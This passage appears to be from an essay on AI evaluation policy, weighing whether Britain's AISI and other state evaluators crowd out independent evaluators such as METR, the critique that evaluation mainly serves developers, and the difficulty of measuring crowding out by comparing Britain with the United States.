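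Evaluators from other industries might add still more. Curi mentions Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor that tests AI for its clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, who like other commercial evaluators has a service to sell, complains that many evaluations ignore how often models write insecure software.

### The argument that evaluation serves the developers

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence think little would be lost if both state and independent evaluators shrank. They argue that finding a dangerous capability is useful only if somebody can stop the developer, and that hardly any law allows this. They add that taxpayers and donors are paying for tests that help companies improve their products and look responsible.

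They also object that evaluation lets a developer carry on until an outsider shows that its model is dangerous, when the developer should have to show that the model is safe. AISI has said that its evaluations are not comprehensive and that it does not aim to designate any system as safe. On this view, the more important kind of crowding out is that evaluation has drawn talent and money away from campaigning for binding rules.

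In reply, defenders of evaluation say that legislators can more easily require a test that already exists. European and Illinois rules on outside assessment have since strengthened this argument. The American government has also begun to act on individual models, such as with export controls on Mythos and Fable. But according to Transformer, CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on that decision, so the decision is weak evidence that evaluation led to action.

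The critics are right that evaluation without consequences mostly helps developers, but crowding out could still be harmful. If AISI displaced METR, it would probably be no more willing to challenge developers, since it says it is not seeking to impose requirements on them and announces partnerships with companies whose models it tests. There is also no reason to assume that METR's staff would become campaigners. Some might go to work for the developers, as earlier staff moves suggest.

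### Comparing Britain with the United States

Britain has a large state institute and the United States a small one, so comparing them seems to offer a simple test. If state evaluation strongly displaces independent evaluation, Britain should have fewer independent evaluators than it would without its institute, and the United States should have lost hardly any.

METR, SecureBio and Redwood Research are all American, while Apollo is the only one of the best-known evaluators based in London. This is consistent with crowding out in Britain, but the United States would probably have more evaluators even if neither government had an institute, because most frontier developers and many of the large donors are there.

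AISI also has effects outside Britain, because it tests, recruits and buys abroad. METR sits on a Californian cybersecurity task force and works with British, American and European authorities, so British and European policy can affect it as well as American policy.

Suppose that AISI hires 100 people and that independent evaluators lose 15 posts in Britain and 15 in the United States as a result. A comparison of the two countries would show no difference, although the true coefficient is −0.3. If AISI also gave American firms contracts that funded 10 posts, the United States would lose only 5 posts while Britain still lost 15. The comparison would then give a coefficient of −0.1, although the true one is −0.2.

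A researcher would probably do better to compare subjects that AISI tests heavily, such as hacking, with subjects it tests little than to compare countries. Demand for testing has grown at different rates across subjects too, so the researcher would need to know how many tests developers wanted as well as how many evaluators there were.
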